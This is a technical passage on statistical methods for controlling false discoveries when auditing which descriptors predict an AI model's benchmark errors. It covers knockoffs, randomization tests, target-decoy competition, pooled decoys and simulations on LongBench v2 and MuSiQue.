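Knockoffs are copies of the descriptors that must meet two conditions. First, if the auditor swaps any set of descriptors, each with its own copy, the joint distribution of all the originals and copies must stay the same. Second, once the original descriptors are known, the copies must provide no further information about the errors. The second condition holds if the auditor builds the copies without looking at the errors.

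Candès and colleagues describe a general method, which draws the copies one at a time, each from the distribution of its original given all the other originals and the copies drawn so far. For the two descriptors in the example, it works like this:

1. Draw the length copy from the lookup label. Mark it "long" with probability 80% if the question needs several lookups, and 20% if not.
2. Draw the lookup copy from the two length labels. Mark it "several lookups" with probability 94% if the original and the copy are both "long", 6% if both are "short", and 50% if they disagree.

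With enough questions, the lifts would be as follows.

| Descriptor | Lift of the original | Lift of its knockoff |
|---|---|---|
| Needs several lookups | 50 points | 26 points |
| Long question | 30 points | 30 points |

The copy of "long question" does as well as the original because both overlap with the lookups to the same degree. The copy of "needs several lookups" also has a substantial lift, but the original's is higher.

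For a large library, this method requires a new conditional distribution at every step, which can be difficult to compute. There is a much simpler recipe for features that follow a joint normal distribution. Scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, let Σ be their correlation matrix, and choose a number s between 0 and 1 for each feature. If *S* is the diagonal matrix of these numbers and *X* is the row of feature values for one example, draw its row of copies from a normal distribution with

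mean X − XΣ⁻¹S and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S.

Each copy then has the same correlations with the other features as its original, and a correlation of 1 − s with the original. A copy identical to the original (s = 0) would meet both conditions, but the original could never score higher than it, so the auditor wants s to be as large as possible. The size of s is limited because the matrix 2Σ − S must have no negative eigenvalues. For two features with a correlation of 0.5, s can be 1, so each copy can be uncorrelated with its original. If the features have a correlation of 0.9 and share the same s, then s can be at most 0.2, so each copy has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original.

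These are *Model-X* knockoffs. They assume nothing about how the errors depend on the descriptors, but they treat the examples as independent draws from a known distribution. The *fixed-X* knockoffs that Barber and Candès originally proposed use only the observed table of features, so its distribution doesn't matter, but they require the outcome to be a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed noise. A model's answers are either right or wrong, so they don't meet this requirement. The standard fixed-X construction also needs at least twice as many examples as features. *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (Freestone, Tarr and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for effects in a chosen direction that lowers the minimum for 41 features from 82 examples to 44.

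### From copies to findings

The auditor next scores the importance of every descriptor and every copy, for example by the size of its lift or of its coefficient in a single regression that includes them all. For each descriptor, the statistic *W* is its score minus its copy's score. Swapping a descriptor with its copy must reverse the sign of that descriptor's *W* and leave the others unchanged, which is called the *sign-flip property*. Almost any scoring method will do, including a neural network, as long as it doesn't use information about which columns are copies.

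The *knockoff+* rule reports every descriptor whose W is at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of descriptors with W ≤ −t) / (number of descriptors with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Suppose a library of 14 descriptors has these values of W, in percentage points: 31, 27, 24, 20, 18, 15, −12, 11, 9, 8, 7, −5, −4 and 3. The table shows some of the possible thresholds.

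| Threshold t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| 15 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% |
| 11 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 29% |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 22% |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 20% |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 4/11 = 36% |

At q = 0.20, the smallest threshold that works is 7, so the auditor reports ten descriptors, even though some higher thresholds fail. At q = 0.10, no threshold works, so the auditor reports nothing.

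### Why negative scores count the false reports

If a descriptor is useless in the conditional sense, swapping it with its copy leaves the joint distribution of the originals, the copies and the errors unchanged. The swap turns its W into −W, so a useless descriptor is as likely to score −12 as 12. The same argument works for any set of useless descriptors at once, so given the sizes of all the W values, the signs of the useless ones are independent fair coin flips.

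So the number of useless descriptors with W ≥ t has the same distribution as the number with W ≤ −t. The auditor can't see how many descriptors with W ≥ t are useless, but can estimate that number by counting all the descriptors with W ≤ −t. Real descriptors seldom have strongly negative scores, so this count is usually not much larger than the number of useless descriptors with W ≤ −t.

The threshold depends on the data, so the proof needs one more step. At the chosen threshold, let V⁺ be the number of useless descriptors on the list and V⁻ the number with equally extreme negative scores. The rule guarantees that the list has at least (1 + V⁻)/q entries, so

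FDP ≤ q × V⁺/(1 + V⁻).

It remains to show that V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1 on average. For two coins, the ratio is 2 if both are positive, 1/2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average is 0.75. For *n* coins it is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Barber and Candès show that the ratio doesn't grow on average as the threshold rises and the smallest scores drop out. A standard theorem about stopping times then implies that using the counts to choose where to stop cannot raise the average above 1. The FDR is therefore at most q.

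The added 1 is essential when there are few findings. Without it, an auditor would report something whenever the W with the largest absolute value was positive. Under the complete null this happens half the time, so the FDR would be at least 50%. Barber and Candès prove a weaker guarantee for the rule without the 1, in which the denominator of the FDP is the number of findings plus 1/q. At q = 0.10 this adds ten to the denominator, as if every list contained ten more correct findings.

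### Ten findings or none

The 1 that knockoff+ adds to the numerator also sets a minimum length for the list. Even if no descriptor has a negative score, a list of *R* findings must satisfy (1 + 0)/R ≤ q, so at q = 0.10 knockoff+ reports at least ten findings or none. The minimum is five at q = 0.20 and 20 at q = 0.05. An auditor with nine descriptors can never report anything at q = 0.10, however strong the evidence.

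The same problem can occur with longer libraries. Suppose eight of 41 descriptors are real, and all eight have larger scores than any of the other 33. A list of eight is too short. The auditor gets a list if the next two scores, which belong to useless descriptors, are both positive. This has a probability of one in four, and the list then contains at least two false reports. In almost all other cases the auditor reports nothing. The FDR is only about 7%, so the guarantee holds, but the auditor never gets the correct list of eight. BH has no minimum list length and could report the eight alone if each had a small enough p-value.

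Under the complete null, knockoff+ at q = 0.10 reports something essentially only when the ten scores largest in absolute value are all positive, which happens about one time in a thousand. An auditor who runs it on data with nothing to find should therefore expect an empty report, and learns little from getting one.

The findings also depend on the random draw of the copies, so two auditors with the same data may report different lists. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) combines several runs. Each run gives every descriptor an *e-value*, a non-negative measure of evidence, and the expected e-values of the useless descriptors add up to no more than the size of the library. The same limit holds for e-values averaged over several runs, so the auditor can select from the averages and keep the FDR guarantee.

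### Resampling one descriptor at a time

The *conditional randomization test*, which Candès and colleagues also propose, gives each descriptor its own p-value. The auditor holds the errors and the other descriptors fixed, redraws one descriptor's labels from their distribution given the other descriptors, and recomputes the statistic. Many redraws give a p-value as random shuffles do, because under the null hypothesis the real labels are one more draw from the same distribution.

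To test "long question", the auditor would randomly relabel each question, marking it "long" with probability 80% if it needs several lookups and 20% otherwise. The lifts computed from these labels would scatter around 30 points, so the observed lift of 30 would be unremarkable. To test "needs several lookups", the auditor would redraw the lookup labels from the lengths, and the lifts would scatter around 18 points. With 200 questions, a lift as large as the observed 50 would be extremely rare.

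A restricted shuffle would run out of matching questions as the number of rival properties grew. Conditional resampling replaces exact matches with a model of how likely each label is given those properties, so it can account for dozens of them at once, provided the model is right.

The auditor can apply Bonferroni or BH to the p-values, so there is no minimum of ten findings. But overlapping descriptors produce dependent p-values, so the gap in BH's theory applies again, whereas the knockoff guarantee allows for any overlap. Recomputing a lift after each redraw takes almost no time, but if the statistic comes from a fitted model, the auditor has to refit the model each time. With 41 descriptors and 999 redraws each, this requires about 41,000 fits, compared with one for knockoffs.

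The *holdout randomization test* avoids refitting. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, split the examples in two. In an audit, the procedure would be:

1. Use one part to train a predictor that forecasts, from the descriptors, whether the audited model will fail.
2. Measure the predictor's loss on the other part.
3. Redraw one descriptor's labels in that second part, given the other descriptors, and measure the loss of the same predictor again. Repeat this *K* times.
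4. Count the redraws that give a loss as low as the original or lower, add 1, and divide by *K* + 1.

If the descriptor carries information that the predictor uses, redrawing it should make the predictions worse. The p-value is valid even if the predictor is bad or an adversary chose it, because a bad predictor can only make the test miss real effects. However, only part of the data is available for testing.

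Like the other methods, this one needs the right distribution for the redraws. Tansey and colleagues cite Shah and Peters's result that testing conditional independence is essentially impossible without some assumption about the joint distribution. To guard against a poor estimate of the distribution, they refit it on random resamples of the data and weight each redraw pessimistically, which tends to make the p-values too large.

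### Testing the model or testing the world

These tests concern a pattern in the world, namely which questions the audited model gets wrong. An auditor may instead want to know which parts of a particular input led the model to its output. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, argue that this calls for a different null hypothesis. A neural network's output is a fixed function of its input, and changing any part of the input will alter the output at least slightly. The auditor therefore knows before collecting any data that the hypothesis that the output does not depend on a given feature is false for every feature.

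Their alternative compares the model's output with what it would produce if a feature's values were replaced with plausible but uninformative ones. The null hypothesis is that the original output tends to be no more extreme than the outputs after replacement. In one image of two impala, a generative model painted over each animal in turn with background. Painting over the animal on the right sharply lowered the probability that a classifier gave to "impala", while painting over the one on the left hardly changed it. LIME, a popular explanation method, had picked the one on the left.

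Burns and colleagues offer two tests. The *Interpretability Randomization Test* draws many replacements for each feature, calculates a p-value from the share of replacements that give an output at least as extreme as the original, and applies BH. The *One-Shot Feature Test* draws a single replacement for each feature, subtracts the resulting score from the original one, and treats the difference like W in the knockoff+ rule. The one-shot test needs much less computation when each replacement comes from a large generative model.

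The guarantee for the One-Shot Feature Test holds only if the differences are independent, which is doubtful for regions of the same image. For several independent images with up to *N* regions each, Burns and colleagues prove only that the FDR is at most *N* times the target. With ten regions and a target of 10%, that bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. In their simulations, both tests kept the FDR within the target. The minimum of ten findings at q = 0.10 applies here too.

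Tansey and colleagues point out that a poor model may rely on a feature that is unrelated to the correct answer. An explanation of the model should include that feature, but a test of which features are related to the correct answer should not select it.

The ordinary conditional null hypothesis usually makes sense for an audit of failures. Two questions can have the same labels for length, lookups and tables, and the model may still get one right and the other wrong, so a descriptor can be irrelevant. Burns and colleagues' objection becomes more serious as the descriptors come closer to specifying the whole input.

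### When the distribution is only an estimate

Sometimes the auditor knows the exact distribution of the descriptors, for example because they generated the test questions by choosing the number of lookups and the table format at random. If those choices are also independent of each other, fresh random draws from the same distributions are valid knockoffs, and the auditor doesn't have to estimate the distribution to build them.

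With an existing benchmark, the auditor has to estimate the distribution. The estimate doesn't require answers from the audited model, so the auditor can also label and use thousands of extra questions of the same kind. But 41 yes/no descriptors have more than two trillion possible combinations, so any estimate has to rely on simplifying assumptions.

*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that the guarantee weakens gradually as the copies depart from proper knockoffs. It measures the departure for each useless descriptor with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the auditor counts only false reports of descriptors with small divergences, the FDR stays close to the target. But the auditor cannot calculate these divergences without knowing the true distribution, so the result cannot be used to check whether a particular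 set of copies is good enough.

The most common shortcut is to treat the features as normally distributed even when they aren't. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, prove that copies matching only the means and covariances of the originals still control the FDR in the limit, provided that W also depends only on means and covariances, as correlations and linear regression coefficients do. In their test on HIV mutation and drug resistance data, where the features are categories, the FDR stayed near the 20% target in almost all cases.

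This is encouraging for yes/no descriptors, but the proof assumes that the numbers of examples and features both grow without limit, so it doesn't cover a library of 41 descriptors and a few hundred questions. Statistics built from simple correlations also miss patterns such as a question having exactly one of a table and a long text. Romano and colleagues go beyond means and covariances by training a neural network to produce copies that change the joint distribution as little as possible when swapped with the originals. This method needs many examples and gives no exact guarantee.

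A pretrained model can supply the conditional distribution instead. In *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, Salem (2026) uses TabPFN, a model trained on many synthetic tables. In most of the 11 simulated settings, tests at the 5% level rejected useless features about 5% of the time or less. The worst rate was 10%, in a setting with strongly correlated features. But that setting had only four useless features and five repetitions, so 10% is two rejections out of 20. A test with a true rejection rate of 5% would give at least two about a quarter of the time. The study is too small to show whether the estimated distribution caused a problem.

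*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) reduces what the auditor has to estimate. For each descriptor, the method fits two simple regressions. One predicts the descriptor from the remaining descriptors, and the second also uses the outcome. Each regression generates a replacement column, and an existing predictor makes forecasts with each column. If the descriptor is useless, knowing the outcome doesn't help to predict it, so both columns have the same distribution and are equally likely to give the lower loss. If the descriptor carries information, the column made using the outcome should give the lower loss.

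Both columns are artificial, so neither gives the predictor an unfair advantage, and the auditor doesn't have to set data aside. In simulations with 300 examples and 50 features, semi-knockoffs detected noticeably more than the holdout randomization test. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove exact error control when the two regression functions are known. When the auditor estimates the functions, they prove only that the two sets of losses become similar as the amount of data grows. They conjecture, with some supporting simulations, that the signs still behave like fair coin flips.

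None of these results corrects for questions that come in groups. If "the document is long" applies to all five questions on a document, but the auditor draws a separate copy for each question, the copy will vary within documents and the original won't. The two then aren't interchangeable, and the original can score higher than the copy for the same reason that a free shuffle gave too many false reports. To avoid this, the auditor would have to draw one label per document and treat documents as the independent examples.

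### Near-duplicates

Strongly correlated features leave the false-report guarantee intact but reduce power. For two features with a correlation of 0.99 and the same s, a valid copy must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, so even an important feature will barely beat its copy. In one of Salem's settings, the outcome depended on one feature, a second feature was nearly identical to it, and the test never detected the real one. In another setting, with an equally close duplicate but a simpler, linear relationship, the test detected the real feature in all five repetitions.

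*Group knockoffs* deal with this by swapping whole groups of similar features. The null hypothesis is that a group adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other groups provide. Gu and He (2024), in *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs*, compared the two approaches using real genetic data on 1,000 variants and simulated outcomes that depended on ten of them. Ordinary knockoffs found around 60% of the important variants at a target FDR of 20%. Group knockoffs found about 80% of the important groups at a stricter target of 10%.

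The gain came with a loss of detail. The reported groups contained more than six variants on average, and most of the important groups had only one variant that mattered. In an audit, the number of words, the number of sentences and "long question" could form one group, and the auditor might learn that length matters but not which measure of it. Gu and He propose a compromise that tests each feature given everything outside its group. It can identify features within a group, but several near-duplicates may pass the test together. Grouping also leaves fewer hypotheses, so a library of 41 descriptors in eight groups could never yield a group-level finding at q = 0.10.

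### Descriptors made from other descriptors

Slice-search tools produce many descriptors of the form "A and B", which cause a more basic problem. Suppose a model fails exactly when a question has both a table and a long text, and the library contains "table", "long text" and "table and long text". The first two labels determine the third, so any valid redraw of the third is identical to the original. The third label therefore has a W of zero and a p-value of 1 in a conditional randomization test.

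The labels "table" and "long text" add nothing to the combined label, which already predicts every failure. All three null hypotheses are therefore true, and reporting any of the three labels would be a false discovery, even though the library contains a perfect explanation. Candès and colleagues describe the same effect for a feature that is the difference between two others, and note that a tiny amount of noise in that feature would make the other two relevant again. But a near-duplicate is no easier to detect than an exact one, so noise would solve the problem of definition without restoring much power. Semi-knockoffs do not help either, because a regression that predicts the combined label perfectly leaves no residual variation.

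The simplest remedy is to leave combinations out of the library. "Table" and "long text" are then both informative, and the auditor can find them, but the result doesn't show that the model fails only when they occur together. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question with a method called Diamond. It trains a model on the original features and their knockoffs and scores pairs of features for effects beyond the sum of their separate contributions. Standard interaction scores did not control the FDR, because pairs of originals scored systematically differently from pairs that included a knockoff. Diamond removes the separate contributions first, and the FDR then stayed within the 20% target in simulations.

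Those simulations used 20,000 examples and 30 features, far more data than most audits have. Chen and colleagues also report that Diamond controlled the FDR even with deliberately invalid knockoffs, made by shuffling each feature separately. But the simulated features appear to have been independent, and shuffling an independent feature already produces something close to a valid knockoff. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether Diamond controls the FDR when descriptors overlap.

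Another option is to ask only about a linear model. The column for "A and B" is not a weighted sum of the columns for A and B, so it can have its own coefficient, and fixed-X knockoffs can test whether that coefficient is zero. The guarantee then depends on the linear model being right. Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara (2026), in *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs*, also assume a linear model when they search for physical equations in a library with many products of simpler terms. They warn that when terms are this closely related, a few spurious ones can be selected even when the FDR is controlled. They remove these in a later pruning step, which has no formal guarantee.

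## What can be proved about pooled and paired decoys

Building a knockoff requires a good model of how the descriptors vary together. A decoy is much easier to build, because an auditor only has to shuffle a descriptor's yes/no labels across the test examples. Like permutation tests, shuffled decoys test only for plain association.

Auditors can use decoys in two ways. They can pair each descriptor with its own decoy and see which has the larger lift, or pool all the decoys to estimate how large a lift chance can produce. Etourneau and Burger (2022), in *Challenging targets or describing mismatches*, call the first method "challenging" and the second "describing", and stress that they rest on different mathematics. Both methods provably limit the FDR, but only under conditions that a library of overlapping descriptors often fails to meet.

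### Scrambled peptides

Decoys come from proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. A laboratory cuts the proteins in a sample into short chains of amino acids, called peptides. A mass spectrometer then breaks up the peptides and records a spectrum of the fragments. *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (Emery, Hasam and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical 30-minute run produces about 18,000 spectra. A search program compares each spectrum with a database of known peptides and returns the best match. It returns a match even when the right peptide is missing from the database, so some matches will be wrong.

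To estimate how many, researchers add decoy peptides, which they make by reversing or shuffling the amino acid sequences of the real ones. The sample should contain none of these, so any match to a decoy must be wrong. *Target-decoy competition* uses them as follows:

1. Compare each spectrum with both the real peptides (the *targets*) and the decoys, and keep only the best match.
2. For a given score threshold, count the target matches (*T*) and the decoy matches (*D*) that reach it.
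3. Estimate the share of wrong matches among the targets as D/T. If a wrong match is equally likely to involve a target or a decoy, *D* decoy matches suggest about *D* wrong target matches.
4. Find the lowest threshold at which the estimate is within the chosen limit, and report the target matches that reach it.

In an audit, each descriptor would compete with a shuffled version of itself, and the one with the larger lift would win. Joshua Elias and Steven Gygi popularised the method in proteomics in 2007. Etourneau and Burger recount that it became the field's standard before any statistical theory supported it.

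### An estimate that is right on average

He, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy for false discovery rate*, prove that for any threshold fixed in advance, D/T is on average at least as high as the true FDR.

Suppose that two matches reach the threshold, one correct and one wrong. Half the time, the wrong match is a target. The true FDP is then 1/2, but the estimate is 0/2, or zero. The other half of the time, the wrong match is a decoy, so the true FDP is zero and the estimate is 1/1, or 100%. The estimate averages 50% and the true FDP averages 25%, so the estimate is conservative on average, although it is far from the true FDP in both cases.

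This is not enough when the data choose the threshold, because looking for a low estimate favours thresholds above which decoys happen to be scarce. In an extreme case given by He and colleagues, a search uses the wrong database, so every match is wrong. As with knockoffs when nothing is real, the best match is a target half the time and then passes any limit, so the FDR is at least 50% even if the limit is 1%.

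They also tested the rule on spectra from worm and human cells, some of which they had altered so that no correct match was possible. With a limit of 5%, the actual FDR reached 50% when there were few correct matches, but was only slightly above the limit when there were many.

The remedy is to use (D + 1)/T, as in the knockoff+ rule. The proof again treats each wrong match as a fair coin flip. On average, fewer than one wrong target comes before the first decoy, or between one decoy and the next, so D + 1 is large enough on average to cover the wrong targets. He and colleagues prove that adding any number smaller than 1 would not control the FDR.

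### When the coin flips are not independent

The proof requires that a wrong match be equally likely to be a target or a decoy, and that the result for one wrong match not affect the others. Etourneau and Burger note that little is known about how well the equal-chance condition holds in proteomics. The condition is easier to justify for an auditor who shuffles labels, because a useless descriptor and its shuffled version are equally likely to have the larger lift whenever the errors are exchangeable.

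Independence is harder to achieve. One peptide can produce many similar spectra, which may all match the same wrong peptide. If that peptide is a target, all the matches count as findings. He et al. show that the FDR can then be at least 50%, even with the added 1. They avoid this by keeping only the best match for each peptide.

The same thing can happen in an audit if the library contains ten copies of one useless descriptor. Suppose the auditor makes all ten decoys with the same shuffle, as the max-T rule requires. Then either all ten copies beat their decoys or all ten lose, each half the time. When they all win, the estimate is (0 + 1)/10, and the auditor reports ten false findings at a limit of 10%. If the auditor shuffles separately for each copy, all ten win only one time in 11. Separate shuffles fix the problem in this example, but the wins of overlapping descriptors are still not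 independent, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Knockoffs do have a guarantee for overlapping descriptors.

### More decoys for each descriptor

Using one decoy per descriptor has the same drawbacks as knockoff+. At a limit of 10%, it reports either no findings or at least ten, and the results depend on the random draw. Emery and colleagues analysed the same yeast data with 100 different sets of decoys. At a limit of 1%, standard target-decoy competition found 76 peptides on average, but none with 33 of the sets.

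Emery and colleagues developed several methods that use more decoys. The simplest to describe gives each hypothesis *d* decoys and counts a win only if the real score beats all of them. A useless descriptor with ten decoys wins one time in 11, so on average there is one false win for every ten losses. The estimate becomes

(1 + losses) / (d × wins),

where only wins and losses with a high enough top score count. With ten decoys per descriptor, a single finding can pass at a limit of 10%. The proof allows every descriptor to have its own distribution of chance scores, as long as its decoys share that distribution. It still requires the scores of different useless descriptors to be independent.

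These guarantees all apply to the average over many audits. In *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion* (Luo, Ebadi and colleagues, 2022), the FDP averaged 4.7% over 900 peptide analyses with a 5% limit, but individual lists could be much worse. Luo and colleagues offer a method that limits the probability of a bad list, but it needs far more evidence. To have at most a 5% chance that more than 10% of the findings are false, the basic version reports nothing unless the real score wins in all 40 of the highest-scoring pairs. A library of 41 descriptors could almost never meet that condition.

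### Procedure A

JANUS, the audit method that Repantis and colleagues propose, uses pooled decoys in a step they call Procedure A. The auditor starts with a library of *L* descriptors and makes *K* decoys. For each decoy, the auditor picks a descriptor at random and shuffles its labels across the discovery set. At a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real descriptors whose lift is at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) the number of decoys that meet the same condition. The estimated FDP is

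(L/K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ)).

The fraction L/K adjusts for the different numbers of descriptors and decoys, and the "max" prevents division by zero. The auditor tries each real descriptor's lift as a threshold and chooses the smallest one at which the estimate is at most 10%. The auditor then uses the holdout set to check every descriptor that reaches the threshold.

In their audit of LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, Repantis and colleagues used 41 descriptors and 100 decoys, so each decoy above the threshold adds 0.41 to the estimated number of false reports. If one decoy passes, the estimated share of false reports is 8.2% for a list of five descriptors, which is acceptable, and 10.25% for a list of four, which is too high.

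Repantis and colleagues state that Procedure A does not guarantee an FDR below the limit. They show that, at a fixed threshold, (L/K) × D(τ) correctly estimates the average number of useless descriptors that would pass if the whole library were useless. But Procedure A chooses its threshold from the data and has no added 1, so it has the same weakness as the original rule in proteomics.

When no decoy reaches a given lift, the estimated number of false reports is zero. Suppose that each decoy and each useless descriptor has a 1% chance of reaching that lift. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 decoys will reach it, yet a library of 41 useless descriptors will produce an average of 0.41 false reports.

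### How often the top score is a real descriptor

A short calculation, which Repantis and colleagues do not give, shows how much this matters. Suppose that all *L* descriptors are useless, and that their scores and those of the *K* decoys are independent draws from one distribution, with no ties. Each of the L + K scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the highest belongs to a real descriptor with probability

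L / (L + K).

For 41 descriptors and 100 decoys, the chance that a descriptor has the highest lift is 41/141, or 29%. When that happens, no decoy reaches that descriptor's lift, so the estimated FDP is zero and Procedure A selects at least one useless descriptor. The real library has overlapping descriptors and tied lifts, but 29% is not far from the 23% that Repantis and colleagues measured at this stage by shuffling the model errors.

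Adding decoys makes the top score less likely to come from a real descriptor, but it also makes each decoy count for less, so with enough of them a descriptor can pass even when some decoys score higher. The table shows the effect for a library of 41 useless descriptors and a limit of 10%, under the same assumptions.

| Decoys (K) | Most decoys that can outscore a lone finding | Chance that the best descriptor passes on its own |
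|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 29% |
| 200 | 0 | 17% |
| 409 | 0 | 9% |
| 410 | 1 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 11% |

Going from 409 decoys to 410 nearly doubles the chance of a false report. With 410 decoys, one decoy above the threshold counts as exactly 0.1 false reports, so a single finding just meets the limit. Adding decoys is therefore not quite a sufficient remedy, although the jumps become smaller as *K* grows.

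The added 1 removes them. Give each descriptor the p-value

p = (1 + D) / (K + 1),

where *D* is the number of decoys with a lift at least as large, and apply BH. In a library of 41 with q = 0.10, a single finding needs a p-value of at most 0.10/41, or 1/410. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so the auditor needs at least 409 decoys. With 100, BH can report only lists of five or more, however strong the best descriptor is. This is a limit on power, not a flaw in the guarantee, and shuffling labels a few hundred more times costs almost nothing.

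### P-values that share one set of decoys

Unlike ordinary permutation p-values, these p-values come from comparing every descriptor with the same decoys, so they will all be too small if the decoys happen to have unusually small lifts.

Statisticians have studied this problem in outlier detection, where an analyst has a sample of normal cases and wants to know which new cases don't belong with them. The analyst scores every case for strangeness and ranks each new one among the normal ones. This rank gives a *conformal p-value*, using the same formula as for pooled decoys. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that comparing every new case with the same sample creates only a form of positive dependence (PRDS) that BH tolerates. BH therefore keeps the FDR within its limit if the new normal cases are independent of one another and of the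 sample.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, prove the same limit under a weaker condition. The scores of the null sample and of the true null hypotheses must be exchangeable with one another, and independent of the scores of the real effects. In an audit, this means nobody could tell the decoys from the useless descriptors by their scores, or by how those scores vary together.

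Mary and Roquain also show that this version of BH amounts to starting with the lowest threshold and raising it until

((1 + D) / (K + 1)) × (L / R) ≤ q,

which is Procedure A's rule with a 1 added to both the decoy count and the number of decoys. When q(K + 1)/L is a whole number, the two rules select the same descriptors. For 41 descriptors and q = 0.10, this happens at 409 decoys, where the FDR under the complete null is exactly 10%. At 410 the rules differ again.

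Their power analysis gives a rule of thumb that the number of decoys should be L/q divided by the number of real effects strong enough to detect. With one such effect among 41 descriptors, an auditor needs about 410 decoys. With six, about 70 are enough, because a longer list allows larger p-values.

Unlike BH, some methods of combining p-values are unreliable when tests share decoys. Fisher's method, for example, adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether there is any effect at all. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many tests as null cases, a nominal 5% Fisher test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. Their large-sample formula gives a false alarm rate of about 8% for 41 descriptors and 100 decoys.

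The guarantee for BH is also an average over possible sets of decoys, so it may not hold for a particular set. With 409 decoys, a useless descriptor has on average a 1 in 410 chance of beating them all, but in about one set out of seven the chance is more than twice that. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values for analysts who cannot obtain more normal cases, whereas an auditor can make more decoys.

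Finally, the auditor has to fix the scoring method before comparing descriptors with decoys. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) notes that other versions of conformal p-values, which let the tested cases influence the score, generally lack the positive dependence that the proof needs. More careful methods allow some learning by giving the scoring method no information about which cases are artificial.

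### Small slices and large ones

A useless descriptor and a decoy have the same distribution of lifts only if their slices are the same size. In the LongBench v2 audit, the discovery set had 55 questions and a slice could contain as few as three. Suppose the model misses 28 of the 55, and the threshold is a lift of 38 points in either direction. A useless descriptor with a three-question slice reaches the threshold whenever the model gets all three right or all three wrong, which happens 24% of the time. If the slice has 27 questions, this falls to 0.7%.

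Procedure A draws its decoys from the whole library, so they include both kinds of slice in the right proportions on average, and the expected number of false reports at a fixed threshold is correct for the library as a whole. But a three-question slice is much more likely than a large one to be a false report. The small slices also raise the threshold for the large ones, as they do with max-T on raw lifts.

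Mixing distributions can also break the guarantee for BH. Emery and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses, both null, and one decoy for each. The first hypothesis and its decoy always score higher than the second pair. With pooled p-values and a limit of 67%, BH makes a false report 75% of the time. They could not find examples with many hypotheses in which BH exceeded its limit by much. Storey's method, which makes BH less strict by estimating how many hypotheses are null, exceeded its limit by much more. In one simulation with 300 hypotheses, its FDR was 24% at a limit of 10%.

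In large libraries, the greater risk with BH may be a loss of power. In another simulation by Emery and colleagues, half of 300 hypotheses were real, but their scores were no higher than the chance scores of other hypotheses. BH with pooled p-values found nothing at any limit up to 65%. Two methods that compared each hypothesis with its own five decoys found 78.5% of the real effects at a limit of 15%.

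*Compound p-values for competition-based testing* (2026) studies a compromise in which each hypothesis has its own decoys, but the p-values are calculated using all the decoys together. It proves that BH then keeps the FDR at or below the chosen limit times an inflation factor. This factor depends only on how many decoys each hypothesis has, so the analyst can calculate it in advance.

For lifts, the auditor can avoid the problem by using the exact hypergeometric p-value, which accounts for the size of the slice and needs no decoys. Decoys are more useful when there is no formula for the score's p-value, for example when a complicated program rates how well an explanation fits the errors.

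### Overlap and the holdout check

Even if all slices were the same size, the proofs for shared decoys would not cover most audits. Useless descriptors overlap, so their lifts tend to rise and fall together, while the lifts of separately shuffled decoys vary independently. The two groups are therefore not exchangeable. Mary and Roquain say that their results do not address permutation-based testing, which assumes that the examples, rather than the test scores, are exchangeable.

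Overlap among descriptors does not always do harm. If all 41 descriptors were copies of one useless descriptor, BH with 100 pooled decoys would report them all only if at most nine decoys did as well or better. The probability of that is 10/101, just under 10%. But an auditor whose descriptors overlap in a more complicated way has no theorem to rely on, even when using BH on exact two-sided p-values.

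The holdout check comes after all this, and Repantis and colleagues warn that filtering a list with a limited FDR does not automatically preserve the limit. Suppose a list has nine real findings and one false one. If the holdout set has too few examples of eight of the real ones, the check will reject them. If the false finding passes along with the ninth real one, half of the final list is false. The check usually removes more false findings than real ones, but a guarantee for the final list would have to cover both stages together.

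## Simulations: how often the tests report nothing real and miss something real

No theorem covers Procedure A followed by a holdout check, but a researcher can run both stages thousands of times on data with a known answer. Shuffling the model's errors across the questions removes any relation between the errors and the descriptors, so every report is false. If the researcher instead plants an effect of known size in artificial data, the share of runs that report it is the procedure's power. Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS both ways.

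### When every report is false

The simulations replayed three audits 50,000 times each: the audits on LongBench v2, on lookups in linked tables, and on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts. Each replay kept the descriptor labels in place and shuffled the errors within the discovery set and within the holdout set. It then made new decoys and ran the whole procedure, including the holdout check, which requires a lift of at least 10 points in the same direction as in the discovery set. The comparison method was BH on exact permutation p-values, with the same 10% limit and holdout check.

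The table gives the share of replays with at least one report.

| Audit | Descriptors / decoys | BH, discovery | BH, after holdout | Procedure A, discovery | Procedure A, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 41 / 100 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |
| Linked tables | 10 / 200 | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 7 / 100 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |

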